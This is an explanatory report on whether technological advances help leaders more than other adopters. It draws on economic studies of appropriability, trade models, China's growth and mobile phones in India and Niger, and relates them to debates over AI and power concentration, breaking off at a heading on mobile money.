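# Relative and absolute gains from technology: does an advance help the leader more than everyone who adopts it?

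## What it means to gain absolutely and to gain relative to others

A new technology can leave nearly everyone who uses it better off and still change who is ahead. A party's absolute gain from a technology is how much better off it is than it was before, or than it would have been without the technology. Its relative gain is the change in its position compared with somebody else's. A farmer who doubles a harvest with new seed gains absolutely even if the neighbours triple theirs, but loses relative to them.

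The question is whether an advance helps the leader in a technology more than it helps everyone else who adopts it. The leader is the firm, laboratory or country with the best version of the technology, and a follower is a rival behind it. An adopter is anyone who uses the technology, whether or not they compete with the leader. For example, a bakery that buys accounting software is an adopter but not a follower. For AI, the answer bears on disputes over whether a single developer or country could pull decisively ahead of the rest and whether AI will concentrate power.

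Much of the evidence comes from general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing. Jovanovic and Rousseau, in a chapter comparing those two, restate the usual criteria, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set out in 1995. Such a technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving (and so keeps lowering its users' costs), and makes further inventions easier. Its wide spread can reduce the leader's relative advantage, because rivals adopt it as well as customers, but its steady improvement gives the leader repeated chances to be first with something better.

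### The other side of the comparison

How an inventor and its customers divide the value of a given technology depends heavily on competition among sellers. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a scenario in which American AI systems instruct workers in German factories on how to build robots. If a single American company sells such systems, it might charge monopoly prices and capture most of the gains from trade, but if several companies compete, most of the gains might go to the German firms that supply the workers and machines.

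Two firms in the same market can often buy the same tool. If it saves them the same amount, competition may lead them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving neither firm ahead. Both still have to adopt it, because a firm that refused would fall behind.

A country's gain includes what its consumers save as well as what its firms earn, so it can do well from a technology invented elsewhere. Countries also face a choice between absolute and relative gains. Suppose the United States leads in AI. Selling AI services abroad raises American GDP, but it also helps the buyers learn and copy. Forethought notes that blocking the sales would lower American GDP but raise the American share of future world GDP. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which of these aims governs how states act.

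In a contest, such as a war or a race for a patent, one side's success is the other's failure and only relative position counts. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, borrows a measure of relative position from chess. Under the Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has about a 90% chance of winning. If both players' ratings rise by 400 points, both play much better chess, but their chances of winning stay the same.

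### Difference, ratio and share

Even for the same two parties, who gains more can depend on the measure. If a technology raises the leader's output from 100 to 150 and the follower's from 40 to 64, the leader gains more units of output (50 versus 24), but the follower's output grows by a larger percentage (60% versus 50%).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 150 |
| Follower | 40 | 64 |
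| Difference | 60 | 86 |
| Ratio of leader to follower | 2.5 | 2.34 |
| Leader's share of the total | 71.4% | 70.1% |

Both have gained absolutely. The difference between them has widened, but the ratio and the leader's share have fallen, because the ratio depends on percentage growth and the difference depends on the amounts added. The follower grew by 60% and the leader by 50%, so the ratio fell. To narrow the difference, the follower would have had to add more than the leader's 50 units, which from a base of 40 means growing by more than 125%. In general, to narrow the difference, the follower's growth rate must be more than the leader's multiplied by the starting ratio between them.

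The measures can conflict for a very long time. If these changes took ten years and the same growth rates continued, the difference would keep widening for the first 119 years, and the follower would draw level after about 142. Someone who tracked only the difference during those 119 years would see the follower falling behind, even though it was on course to catch up.

Economists have met this problem when studying inequality. Ravallion (2004), in *Competing Concepts of Inequality in the Globalization Debate*, compares two households with incomes of $1,000 and $10,000. If both incomes double, the richer household is still ten times richer, but the difference grows from $9,000 to $18,000. Ravallion calls the ratio-based concept relative inequality and the difference-based one absolute inequality. Absolute inequality still compares two parties, so it is not the same as an absolute gain. People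 disagree about which concept the word "inequality" means. In Amiel and Cowell's surveys of university students, 60% judged inequality by the relative concept and 40% by the absolute one.

Measuring inequality in absolute rather than relative terms can change an empirical finding. Ravallion compared changes in inequality with growth in average income, using about 120 pairs of household surveys from the 1990s, each pair covering one developing country at two dates. Changes in the standard Gini index, which depends on relative incomes, had almost no correlation with growth (−0.06). Changes in a version of the index based on absolute differences were strongly correlated with growth (0.64), so absolute inequality tended to rise more where average income grew faster.

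Niño-Zarazúa, Roope and Tarp, writing for VoxEU in 2016, found that global income inequality fell in relative terms between 1975 and 2010 but rose dramatically in absolute terms. The relative Gini fell from 0.739 to 0.631, mainly because China and India grew so fast. They calculate that even if every country had eliminated inequality within its borders, absolute inequality would still have been much higher than 40 years earlier, because the dollar gap between average incomes in rich and poor countries had grown so much.

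Whether the difference or the ratio is the better measure depends on the purpose. Ravallion suggests, without testing it, that inequalities of power may track absolute differences more closely than ratios. This idea has some merit when the price of a thing is the same for every buyer. A chip factory costs the same whoever builds it, so a party with 86 more than its rival can pay for projects that an extra 60 would not cover. Where two sides bid against each other for the same engineers, or wear down each other's forces, the ratio is probably the better guide. This report measures relative gain by ratios and shares unless it specifies the difference.

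### A lead measured in time

People who follow AI often state a lead in months. *A New Measure of Disparities in Development* (Sicherl, 1987) formally defines this kind of lead as the time between one party reaching a given level and the other reaching it. In one of its examples, men's wages in 1976 were 37% higher than women's. Men had already earned the women's 1976 wage in 1969, so women's wages also lagged men's by seven years.

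Growth links the lag to the ratio. Let the leader's output grow at a steady rate g, and let the follower travel the same path T years behind. At any moment the follower stands where the leader stood T years ago, and since then the leader has grown by a factor of e^(gT), where e is about 2.718. That factor is the ratio between them:

ratio = e^(gT)

When a follower stays a fixed number of years behind the leader, faster growth widens the relative gap between them. With a lag of five years and growth of 2% a year, the leader is e^0.1, or 1.11, times as large as the follower. With the same lag and growth of 30% a year, the leader is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as large.

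The two growth rates are roughly the ends of a debate about AI. One of the debaters in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* says GDP per head grew by about 2% a year over the 20th century, and calculates that ten years of growth at 20% would equal about 90 years of progress at the old pace. On that calculation, a country that kept to 2% during such a decade would end it some 80 years behind. "Explosive growth" usually means a rate of at least 30%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even, but warned against high confidence in that estimate. By contrast, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years in total. If Acemoglu is right, a country that adopts AI five years late forgoes something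 like 1% of output, so the delay hardly matters.

Solved for the time lag, the formula gives T = ln(ratio)/g. Sicherl's main point is that for a given ratio, the lag shrinks as growth rises. If the ratio stays at 1.11 while growth rises from 2% to 30%, the five-year lag shrinks to four months. So acceleration by itself does not favour the leader; the effect depends on whether the lag or the ratio stays constant as growth rises.

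Kokotajlo's 2019 essay argued that a technological lead of a given length would matter far more in a faster world, and that a leader could plausibly keep such a lead for several years. In 2021 Kokotajlo retracted part of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* because it conflated a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in clock time. The correction uses two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows but the gap stays at three seconds, as when each party speeds up through its own discoveries. If 90% of the leading car's acceleration instead comes from a wind that blows equally on both, as when most new ideas are public, the distance still grows slightly but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Assuming a constant lag therefore means assuming that each party's progress comes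 from its own discoveries, which is a fairly demanding assumption.

A phrase like "six months ahead" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the leader was at the follower's present level six months ago, or that the follower will need six months to reach the leader's present level. Sicherl separates the two because the first depends on the leader's past growth and the second on the follower's future growth. For AI they may differ by a factor of about two. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models what happens when a leading developer halts, uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These give a raw lead of 4 to 8 months, but roughly 12 months for the follower to catch a leader that has stopped. In the model, the follower advances through its own research at speed a, and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge, which closes a share δ of the remaining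 gap G each month. Its total speed is a + δG, so it slows down as G shrinks and there is less left to copy. If diffusion supplies four-fifths of the follower's speed when the leader halts, and its own research speed stays constant, catching up takes about twice as long as the raw lead implies. That proportion is close to the 81% in one of the paper's calibrations, which is a result of the model, not a direct measurement.

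### Having a technology first and using it better

A leader can be ahead because it has something others lack, or because it gets more out of what everyone has. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report on competition between two economic blocs, builds this distinction into a model of a future in which AI can do any human job. Technology quality is how much a bloc's AI raises productivity wherever the bloc uses it. Deployment intensity is how far the bloc has put AI to work across its economy. The gap in income per person then splits into parts:

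income gap = α × capital gap + (1 − α) × (quality gap + deployment gap)

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means the blocs are equal. α is capital's share of output. In this example, α is one third and both blocs have the same capital per person. If their AI is equally good but deployment gives the leader twice as much effective labour per person, the leader's income is 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, times the follower's. If they deploy AI equally but the leader's technology makes labour twice as productive, the ratio is the same. We therefore cannot tell from income figures alone which kind of lead a bloc has.

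A relative gain should end sooner than an absolute one. Sytsma defines a first-mover advantage as a "time-limited" lead, and it is limited because it depends on others not yet having the technology. Suppose two firms each produce 100, and a new machine adds 20. The leader installs it now and the follower in five years. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's rises to 1.2 for five years and then returns to 1, while both firms keep the extra 20. *AI and the Economy* (2026) expects a similar course for AI, with early adopters taking a larger share of the first gains and many of those gains spreading as adoption widens, but it does not say how long this should take.

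The early firm still keeps five years of extra earnings. Once the follower buys the machine, the early firm's lead lasts only if something renews it, such as a better machine that arrives before the follower has the old one, or earnings invested in research or equipment that the follower cannot match. An advantage from using the machine better does not end when the follower buys it, because the purchase does not include the skill to run it. Rivals can gain that skill by hiring and learning, but often slowly.

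Several factors affect who gains from a technology and by how much. Prices determine how much of its value the maker keeps and how much goes to buyers. How quickly followers share in the gains depends on adoption, which includes both how soon a country or firm takes up a technology and how heavily it then uses it. Use of AI already differs widely between richer and poorer countries. Complementary assets are the skills, data, management, capital and distribution that a party needs to profit from a technology, and they can make the same purchase worth far more to one buyer than to another. A leader can also reinvest its gains from a temporary lead to win the next one. In contests, a small edge may be enough to win the whole prize, even when both sides have become far more capable.

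## How falling prices pass gains from makers to buyers

A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can hold its price and keep the saving, or cut its price and pass the saving on to its customers. Competition usually forces the price down eventually, because rivals copy the method and undercut anyone who still charges the old price. Economists call the customers' gain consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to them minus what they pay for it. An innovation's appropriability is the share of its value that the innovator keeps as profit.

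If appropriability (the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep) is low, an inventor can transform an industry and still gain little compared with its customers as a group. The best-known estimate for a whole economy, from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004), is that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total value of innovation. This figure depends on an unusual definition of profit and several assumptions.

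### How Nordhaus arrived at 2.2%

Nordhaus set out to measure Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. These are profits above the normal return to investment and risk-taking. If a company spends $100 million on research and earns only as much as an equally risky investment would have paid, its Schumpeterian profit is zero.

Suppose a competitive industry sells a part for $100, which is also what it costs to make. An inventor finds a way to make it for $80. Nordhaus assumes the inventor can at first keep some fraction α of the $20 saving. If α is 7%, the price falls to $81.40, so the inventor earns $1.40 on each part and the buyer saves $18.60.

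The inventor's share then shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the method and better products arrive. In the model it shrinks at a steady rate λ, so after s years the inventor keeps αe^(−λs) of the saving. If λ is 20% a year, the $1.40 falls to about 52 cents after five years and 19 cents after ten.

An economy has a stream of such inventions, and at any moment firms are earning full margins on the newest ones and the remnants of margins on older ones. If productivity grows at a steady rate h, these add up to a profit margin over costs of

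margin = αh / (λ − h)

With α at 7%, λ at 20% and productivity growth of 1.3% a year, which is roughly what Nordhaus's results imply for the period, the margin is about 0.5%.

Company accounts do not separate Schumpeterian profits from other profits, so Nordhaus had to infer α. He used US Bureau of Labor Statistics data on American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. If innovators keep part of what they create, capital income should be higher relative to costs when productivity grows faster, and the strength of that relationship gives α. Productivity here means multifactor productivity, which rises when output grows by more than extra labour and capital explain. Nordhaus estimated the relationship in eight ways, combining annual figures or ten-year averages, levels or changes, and a linear or non-linear equation. The estimates ranged from 5.9% to 10.4%, and he took 7% as the central value.

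Nordhaus could not also estimate λ, the depreciation rate, from the data. A version of the model that would have done so gave negative rates, so Nordhaus assumed 20% a year, which fits evidence on how quickly patent holders stop paying to renew their patents. Other researchers' estimates of how fast research and development (R&D) loses its value ranged from 10% to 25%.

The last step compares the innovators' shrinking slice with a saving that lasts forever. Nordhaus assumes that the economy grows at 3% a year (g) and discounts future profits at 10% (r). The paper does not print a formula for this step, but the model implies

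innovators' share = α(r − g) / (r − g + λ)

A saving that starts at $1 a year and grows with the economy has a present value of 1/0.07, or about $14.29. The innovator's share starts at 7 cents and has a present value of 0.07/0.27, or about 26 cents, which is 1.8% of the total. Using 8.3%, the average of the eight estimates of α, instead of 7% gives 2.2%, which may be the source of the headline figure. Nordhaus reports a range of 1.3% to 3.3% across all variants.

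What if imitation is slower? There are two ways to rework the formula, and they move the answer in opposite directions.

| Yearly decay of profits (λ) | Innovators' share if α stays at 7% | Average α re-estimated for that λ | Innovators' share with that α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.0% | 17.4% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

If stronger patents slowed future imitation and nothing else changed, halving the decay rate would raise the innovators' share from 1.8% to 2.9%. Stopping imitation altogether would raise it only to 7%, because buyers get 93% of the saving from the first day. But if imitation was slower than Nordhaus assumed throughout 1948–2001, the innovators' share was lower. Schumpeterian profits over that period were 0.55% to 0.6% of output whichever decay rate we choose, so if they lasted longer, innovators must have initially kept a smaller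 share of the saving from each innovation.

### What the estimate does and does not cover

Nordhaus's 2.2% leaves out the cost of R&D and a normal return on it, both of which customers also pay. Don Boudreaux, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004), therefore misread the result when he took it to mean that society pays $2.20 for every $100 of welfare it gets from innovation.

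Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, compared the economy-wide benefits of innovation with its costs. They excluded "business stealing", where one innovator's profit is another's loss, and accounted for delays in diffusion and the capital investment that new ideas require. *Fact of the Week* (2021), from the American think tank ITIF, gives their result as about $5 of social gains per dollar of R&D. Suppose a firm spends that dollar and earns a normal return, so that its receipts are also worth $1 in present value. The firm has collected a fifth of the social gain, but its profit by Nordhaus's definition is zero. Nordhaus's 2.2% and this 20% can therefore both be right, because the lower figure is closer to how much richer innovation makes the innovator, while the higher one is closer to how much money it takes in, including what it needs to pay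 researchers and build laboratories.

The $5 estimate is uncertain. Marginal Revolution's *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020) notes that better health may not show up in GDP and that other countries benefit from American research, both of which would raise the estimate. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, redid the calculation for an extra dollar of R&D instead of the average dollar and was substantially uncertain how much weight to give the result. This work supports Nordhaus's view that most of the value goes to others, but it doesn't test his 2.2% figure because none of it estimates how makers and buyers split the surplus.

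Nordhaus also divides profits by the value of all productivity growth, including growth that no firm could have charged for. Some of it came from better weather forecasts, one of the paper's examples, and some from inventions made abroad. If half of productivity growth came from such sources, innovators' share of the value of their own inventions would be about twice the 2.2% estimate, or a little over 4%. But the profits are those of American business as a whole, including imitators, so the original inventors may have kept less than 2.2%.

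Business cycles could also distort the estimates, since profits and productivity both tend to rise in a boom for reasons unrelated to invention. Nordhaus blames the cycle for the failure to estimate λ. But the cycle probably did not inflate α, because the ten-year averages, which smooth out most of it, gave higher values of α than the annual data did.

I think a more important assumption in the formula is that each invention's savings count forever, because somebody else might have made the same invention later. If they would have done so after ten years, only ten years of savings and profits count, and the formula's 1.8% becomes 3.4%.

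Finally, the 2.2% is an average over the whole economy, so it is a poor forecast of what any one dominant firm, such as a phone maker or AI developer, will keep. Nordhaus notes that drug companies seem to capture a substantial fraction of the value of new products while their patents last, whereas farming productivity grew very rapidly without high profits for farmers or equipment makers. In the formula, a firm that starts with half of the saving and loses its advantage at 5% a year ends up with 29% of the total.

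Even a small share of an innovation's value can be a large relative gain for one firm. Suppose an innovation is worth $100 billion, and its only maker keeps 2.2% while 100 million buyers split the rest equally. The maker gains $2.2 billion and each buyer gains $978. The buyers together gain far more than the maker, but the maker gains over two million times as much as any one buyer. The comparison with a single buyer matters more if the concern is the firm's power over the people who use its product.

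Investors have lost a great deal of money by assuming that innovators keep most of the value they create. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, considered a jump in productivity growth in computers, software and communications in the late 1990s. If firms in those industries had captured most of the resulting surplus, their market value should have risen by about $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. (The text puts the assumed share at 90%, but a footnote puts it at half.) With a 7% share, the justified rise was $410 billion. Nordhaus attributed the bubble to the alchemist fallacy, a name that suggests an alchemist who learns to make gold and forgets that its price will fall.

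### Why some makers keep more than others

The British company EMI developed the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays, and introduced it in the United States in 1973. EMI lost its market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of a 1986 paper, Teece uses the case to ask why inventors so often lose to firms that come later. Teece also cites Bowmar, which introduced the pocket calculator and went out of business, and Royal Crown, which introduced the first diet cola. Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed Royal Crown almost at once.

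Teece argues that how much an innovator profits depends partly on how easily others can copy the innovation. Coca-Cola can sell its drink to anyone while keeping the syrup formula secret, but anyone who read about the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources, could use it. Written knowledge spreads more easily than know-how that people can pass on only by demonstration. Rivals can invent around many patents at modest cost, and Teece considers strong protection the exception.

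The rest of the answer is complementary assets, which for Teece include manufacturing, marketing and after-sales service. Some are generic, such as a factory whose ordinary equipment can make running shoes of a new design. Others are specialised, meaning that the innovation depends on the asset or the asset depends on the innovation. Mazda's rotary-engine car needed repair shops equipped for that engine, and the shops had little use without the cars. Teece calls an asset with this mutual dependence cospecialised.

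An innovator can rent generic assets from many competing suppliers, so those suppliers have little power to demand a share of the profit. Specialised assets are scarce, so if rivals can copy the innovation, they compete with the innovator for them, and whoever already owns those assets is in the best position to profit. EMI's scanner was easy enough for others to imitate, and hospitals needed training, support and servicing that established medical equipment suppliers could provide and EMI could not.

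Strong protection gives an innovator time to build or buy what it lacks, or may let it license its technology instead. Universal Oil Products, for example, developed refining processes and licensed them to oil companies. In petrochemicals, licensees often depend on the innovator for a catalyst that they cannot reproduce by analysing it, so they risk having to close their plants if they break the agreement.

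A follower with the right complementary assets can win with ordinary technology. According to Teece, neither the design nor the components of IBM's 1981 personal computer were advanced, but IBM had shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984. Makers of compatible machines later took most of the market, and IBM sold its PC business in 2005, although Teece had thought IBM might have overtaken Apple for good. Complementary assets can lose their value, for example when a product becomes so standard that buyers no longer care who supports it.

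In Nordhaus's terms, strong protection raises α and lowers λ, while scarce complementary assets determine which firm collects the profit. Buyers may do equally well whichever firm that is, but it can matter more to countries. When EMI lost, most of the profits and jobs from a British invention went to other countries. Teece suggests that the ability to invent may be the last advantage a declining economy loses.

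### A leading country and its imitators

A country's lead in technology can benefit its workers even if its inventors make no profit. *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income* (Krugman, 1979) shows how, using a model in which an advanced North invents products and a South later learns to make them. Each year, the North increases the total number of products by a fraction i, and the South learns to make a fraction t of the products that only the North could make before. The North therefore has a new product to itself for an average of 1/t years.

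In the long run, the number of exclusively Northern products for each Southern one settles at i/t. *The Krugman model with product innovation*, a set of lecture slides, derives what this means for wages. An hour of labour makes one unit of any product, and competition keeps each price equal to the wage of the people who make it. Southern wages are lower, so the South takes over every product that it learns to make. Buyers everywhere choose between expensive new products and cheap old ones, and a parameter θ between 0 and 1 measures how readily they substitute one product for another. The result is

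Northern wage / Southern wage = (i/t × Southern labour / Northern labour)^(1−θ)

A longer list of exclusive products raises demand for Northern labour. A larger Southern workforce has to make more of the same old products, which lowers the prices of those products and Southern wages. If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, the North also makes old products, and wages in the two regions are equal.

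With equal workforces and a θ of 0.5, Northern workers earn twice as much as Southern ones when i/t is 4. If the North doubles its rate of invention and copying does not speed up, the wage ratio rises to 2.83. If invention and copying both double, the ratio stays at 2, even though the South now gets each product in half the time. The ratio depends on the rate of invention multiplied by the length of the lag, as it did for the follower that stayed a fixed number of years behind a growing leader.

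The model also gives absolute incomes. The next table shows income per worker in a world with 100 products, on a scale where 100 is what each worker would earn if both regions could make everything.

| i/t | Products made in the North | Products made in the South | Wage ratio | North's real income | South's real income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90 | 10 | 3 | 120 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 2 | 120 | 60 |
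| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Faster copying raises the South's income in every row. When i/t falls from 9 to 4, the North's income falls relative to the South's but not in absolute terms, because lower prices for the products that moved to the South make up for the loss of exclusive products. When i/t falls from 4 to 1, the lower prices no longer make up for that loss, and the North's income falls by a sixth.

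Faster invention in the North, by contrast, adds to the total number of products. The South can immediately buy more new products and later learns to make more of them, so it gains absolutely while its relative wage falls. As *A Dynamic North South Model of Demand Induced Product Cycles* summarises the model, the North must keep innovating to hold both its relative and its absolute position.

The main weakness of Krugman's model is that it takes the rates of innovation (i) and technology transfer (t) as given. In *Endogenous Product Cycles* (1989), Grossman and Helpman let firms decide whether to invent or copy. Northern firms develop a product when they expect its profits to cover the cost, knowing that a Southern firm may copy it at any time, and Southern firms have to pay for reverse engineering. The size of each region's workforce then affects how much the North invents and the South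 copies. A larger South lowers the North's relative wage in this model, whereas it raises it in Krugman's. The labour term in Krugman's formula is therefore much less secure than his basic point that exclusive products support high wages.

### When the follower improves at what the leader sells

In Krugman's model, the South learns to make the North's products. A follower can also get better at what it already makes, which usually benefits the leader. Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, analyzed both cases to correct the claim that a country's winners from freer trade always gain more than its losers lose. The article attributes this claim to economists such as Alan Greenspan and Gregory Mankiw.

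Samuelson's example has two countries and two goods. The United States has 100 workers and China has 1,000. An American worker can make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 of good 2, while a Chinese worker can make 0.05 of good 1 or 0.2 of good 2. People in both countries spend half their income on each good. America is better at making both, but its advantage is far greater in good 1, so under free trade America makes only good 1 and China only good 2. Trade doubles both countries' incomes.

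Samuelson then gives China one of two inventions. The first quadruples China's productivity in good 2, which China exports. The second raises China's productivity in good 1, which America exports, from 0.05 to 0.8.

| | US income per head | China's income per head | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Free trade | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| After China improves in its own export | 2.0 | 0.2 | 10 |
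| After China improves in America's export | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

China's income per head doubles whether it improves at making good 1 or good 2, but the effect on America depends on which good it is. When China improves at making good 2, the price of that good falls and American buyers get a share of the gain, as customers do in Nordhaus's model. America's income per head then doubles too. If demand for the good hardly responds to its price, though, the price can fall so far that China ends up poorer. When China improves at making good 1, it no longer needs to buy that good from America. Each country can then do as well alone as by trading, so America loses everything it had gained from trade and its income per head halves.

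Samuelson says this example is extreme. An appendix gives a milder one, with a third good that both countries make at first. China doubles its productivity in that good and takes over all of its production. World output rises by 19%, but American income falls by 20.6% and America's share of world income drops from a half to a third. This loss occurs even though every American worker still has a job, and it lasts as long as the new technologies do.

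A tariff would not undo America's loss in either example. In the two-good case, America earns 0.5 per head with or without trade once China has the invention. In the three-good case, American income falls from 52.9 to 42.0, and without trade it would be lower still, at 33.3. America could have avoided the loss only if China had not acquired the technology. Samuelson does not endorse protection, and warns that a democracy's attempts to defend itself often harm it.

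The damage is also limited. America can lose at most its entire gain from trade in this way, so a large country that trades little has little to lose. Samuelson thinks that in practice the effect has slowed leaders' growth without making them poorer. The American share of world output fell from almost half in 1945 to perhaps a fifth or a quarter by the early 2000s, while Americans became richer in absolute terms.

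Adding more countries weakens Samuelson's result. Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang (2014), in *The Global Welfare Impact of China*, found that most countries would gain more if China caught up in its weakest industries than if it improved equally in all of them. Equal improvement would bring them almost no gain. With many countries, America's gain from trading with China depends on how China differs from all of America's suppliers together, and China can become more like America while becoming less like the rest. In the model in *Globalization of Production and the Technology Transfer Paradox*, a leader can benefit even from losing an export to imitators, but only if the South's workforce is small enough compared with the North's.

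### How much China's growth changed other countries' incomes

Hsieh and Ossa (2016), in *A Global View of Productivity Growth in China*, measured these effects for 1995 to 2007, when China grew very rapidly. They estimated productivity growth in each Chinese industry, then used a model of world trade to calculate how that growth alone would have changed incomes elsewhere. In the model, a country can lose through the price effects in Samuelson's examples, but also if its firms shrink in industries where profits are high or leave industries where buyers particularly value domestic variety.

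Over the 12 years, the total effect of China's productivity growth on the world's 14 largest economies ranged from a loss of 0.2% of real income to a gain of 0.2%, with an average of zero. Hsieh and Ossa give two reasons for the small effect. First, imports from China made up only 1.3% of spending on average in 2007, so changes in their price had little effect on real income. Second, China's productivity growth was not strongly concentrated in either its own export industries or those of its rivals, so gains and losses largely cancelled out.

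The exact range is uncertain because the estimates come from different versions of Hsieh and Ossa's model. Their February 2011 draft gave an average gain of 0.48% for the rest of the world between 1992 and 2007, and their September 2011 draft gave a range from a loss of 1.2% to a gain of 3.6% for individual regions. All of these estimates are small compared with China's own growth, and none shows a large loss for any region. They are evidence that Samuelson's second case, though logically sound, did little harm to the leading economies in this period.

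That evidence has two limits. First, the effects could be much larger if a follower supplied 20% of a leader's spending instead of 1.3%, or made most of its progress in the leader's main exports. Second, national averages hide large differences between people. Hsieh and Ossa cite Autor and colleagues, who found that American local labour markets more exposed to Chinese imports had higher unemployment, lower workforce participation and lower wages.

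## Mobile phones: who gained from a technology that reached almost everyone

Mobile phones are the strongest case for the view that a technology can make almost everyone better off, whoever invents it. Suri and Jack (2016) report in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* that nearly every adult in Kenya had a mobile phone within 15 years of the technology's introduction. *Are mobile phones changing social networks?* (2011) notes that mobile phones spread faster in India than any other technology in recent memory.

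Landlines never reached most people in poor countries. A landline company has to run a wire to each home before it earns anything there, and it usually needs customers who can pay a monthly bill. A mobile tower serves everyone within range, and people with small or irregular incomes can buy a cheap handset and prepay for calls in small amounts. Mobile phones also don't depend much on older infrastructure. By about 2016, 96% of Kenyan households had a mobile phone, although fewer than half had electricity, according to survey figures in Gubbins (2017), *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*.

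The phones' value to their users is harder to establish, because people who buy phones early tend to be richer already. The best studies get around this by comparing places that services reached at different times.

### Fish in Kerala and grain in Niger

In the 1990s, fishermen at sea off Kerala, in southern India, could not find out what buyers were paying at other beaches. Most markets opened for only three hours, fuel was expensive and nobody could afford to store fish overnight, so fishermen sold at their local beach. On 14 January 1997, eleven fishermen found no buyers left at Badagara and dumped their catch in the sea. At two beaches within 15 kilometres, where the price was almost 10 rupees a kilogram, 27 buyers were about to go home without fish.

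Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, surveyed 300 sardine-fishing crews at 15 beaches every week from September 1996 to May 2001. Phone coverage reached the area in three stages, so Jensen could compare beaches that had just received it with beaches that did not yet have it. The table shows how much prices differed between the five beaches in each region on the same morning, measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average).

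| | Before any coverage | After first region connected (1997) | After second region connected (1998) | After third region connected (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First region | 68% | 14% | 8% | 7% |
| Second region | 62% | 55% | 12% | 8% |
| Third region | 69% | 57% | 54% | 14% |

Each region's price differences changed little until the region got mobile coverage, then collapsed. A trend that affected the whole coast, such as better boats, could not easily produce this pattern. Before phones, almost all fishermen sold locally. Afterwards, 30–40% sold elsewhere on a typical day. The share who could not sell their catch fell from 5–8% to zero.

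Fishermen's average profits rose by 133 rupees a day, or about 9%, after the cost of phones and extra fuel. They got about 5% less for each kilogram but sold more fish. Shoppers paid just under 4% less for sardines, and their consumer surplus rose by 6%. The gain for each person was tiny, about 0.6% of average monthly spending.

Fishermen without phones also gained, with their profits rising by 97 rupees a day, compared with 184 for phone users. When the local catch was large, boats with phones took their fish elsewhere, which left more buyers for everyone else.

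It is less clear whether phone users pulled ahead in relative terms. They tended to have larger boats, so they probably earned more to begin with. If they had been earning 1.9 times as much as non-users, both groups' profits rose by the same percentage. The estimates are also imprecise, with standard errors of 90 rupees for users and 47 for non-users, so the true gains may have been much closer together or further apart.

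A phone gave its owner the greatest advantage over rivals when few of them had one. On that January morning, a boat arriving at Badagara could have made as much as 3,400 rupees more by going to the next market. But each boat that switches markets lowers the price where it lands and raises the price at the beach it avoids. Before phones, the price difference between two markets in the same region exceeded the cost of travelling between them 54–60% of the time, compared with only 3–8% afterwards. Competition among phone users had removed most of the profit from knowing prices that others did not, but the whole coast still benefited from wasting fewer fish.

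For *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, Srinivasan and Burrell (2015) returned to the area in 2012 and conducted 80 formal interviews over three months. They found no reason to reject Jensen's main result about market efficiency, but found that prices mattered much more to some fishermen than to others. The largest operations used crews of 45–50 and could land several tonnes of fish, so even a small price difference justified a trip to another market. Boats with crews of four or five typically brought back 400–500 kilograms and usually sold at home. One owner had sold elsewhere only five or six times in the past year.

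Owners of the large boats also had better contacts. They borrowed from investors at several beaches, who could auction the catch wherever the boats landed. By 2012 a phone cost as little as 700 rupees and every boat carried one, so having a phone no longer gave anyone an advantage. A network of auctioneers still did, which makes the network a complementary asset in Teece's sense.

Srinivasan and Burrell also found lenders who required borrowers to sell to them, and buyers who colluded to keep prices down. Jensen's fishermen had reported neither. Both accounts may be accurate, since the studies are more than a decade apart. The difference matters for other places because someone who must sell to a lender gains little from learning that another buyer would pay more. In Kerala, fishermen's co-operatives had already weakened the hold of moneylenders, who used to buy the catch at whatever price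 they chose.

Sardines also spoil within a day, much sooner than grain, which made poor information unusually costly. In Niger, grain markets met once a week and traders travelled long distances to learn prices, according to Proparco, a French development finance institution. *Information from markets near and far* (Aker, 2010) found that the arrival of mobile coverage between 2001 and 2006 reduced price differences between grain markets by 10–16%, far less than the fall of roughly 80% in Kerala. The effect was stronger between markets with higher transport costs, perhaps because a wasted trip cost more.

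Traders in Niger were better placed than farmers to use mobile phones. By 2008, about 90% of the agricultural markets that researchers tracked had coverage, but only 44% of the population did, and service remained limited in the villages where most farmers lived. We therefore cannot conclude from smaller differences in grain prices between markets that farmers benefited.

### Mobile money in Kenya

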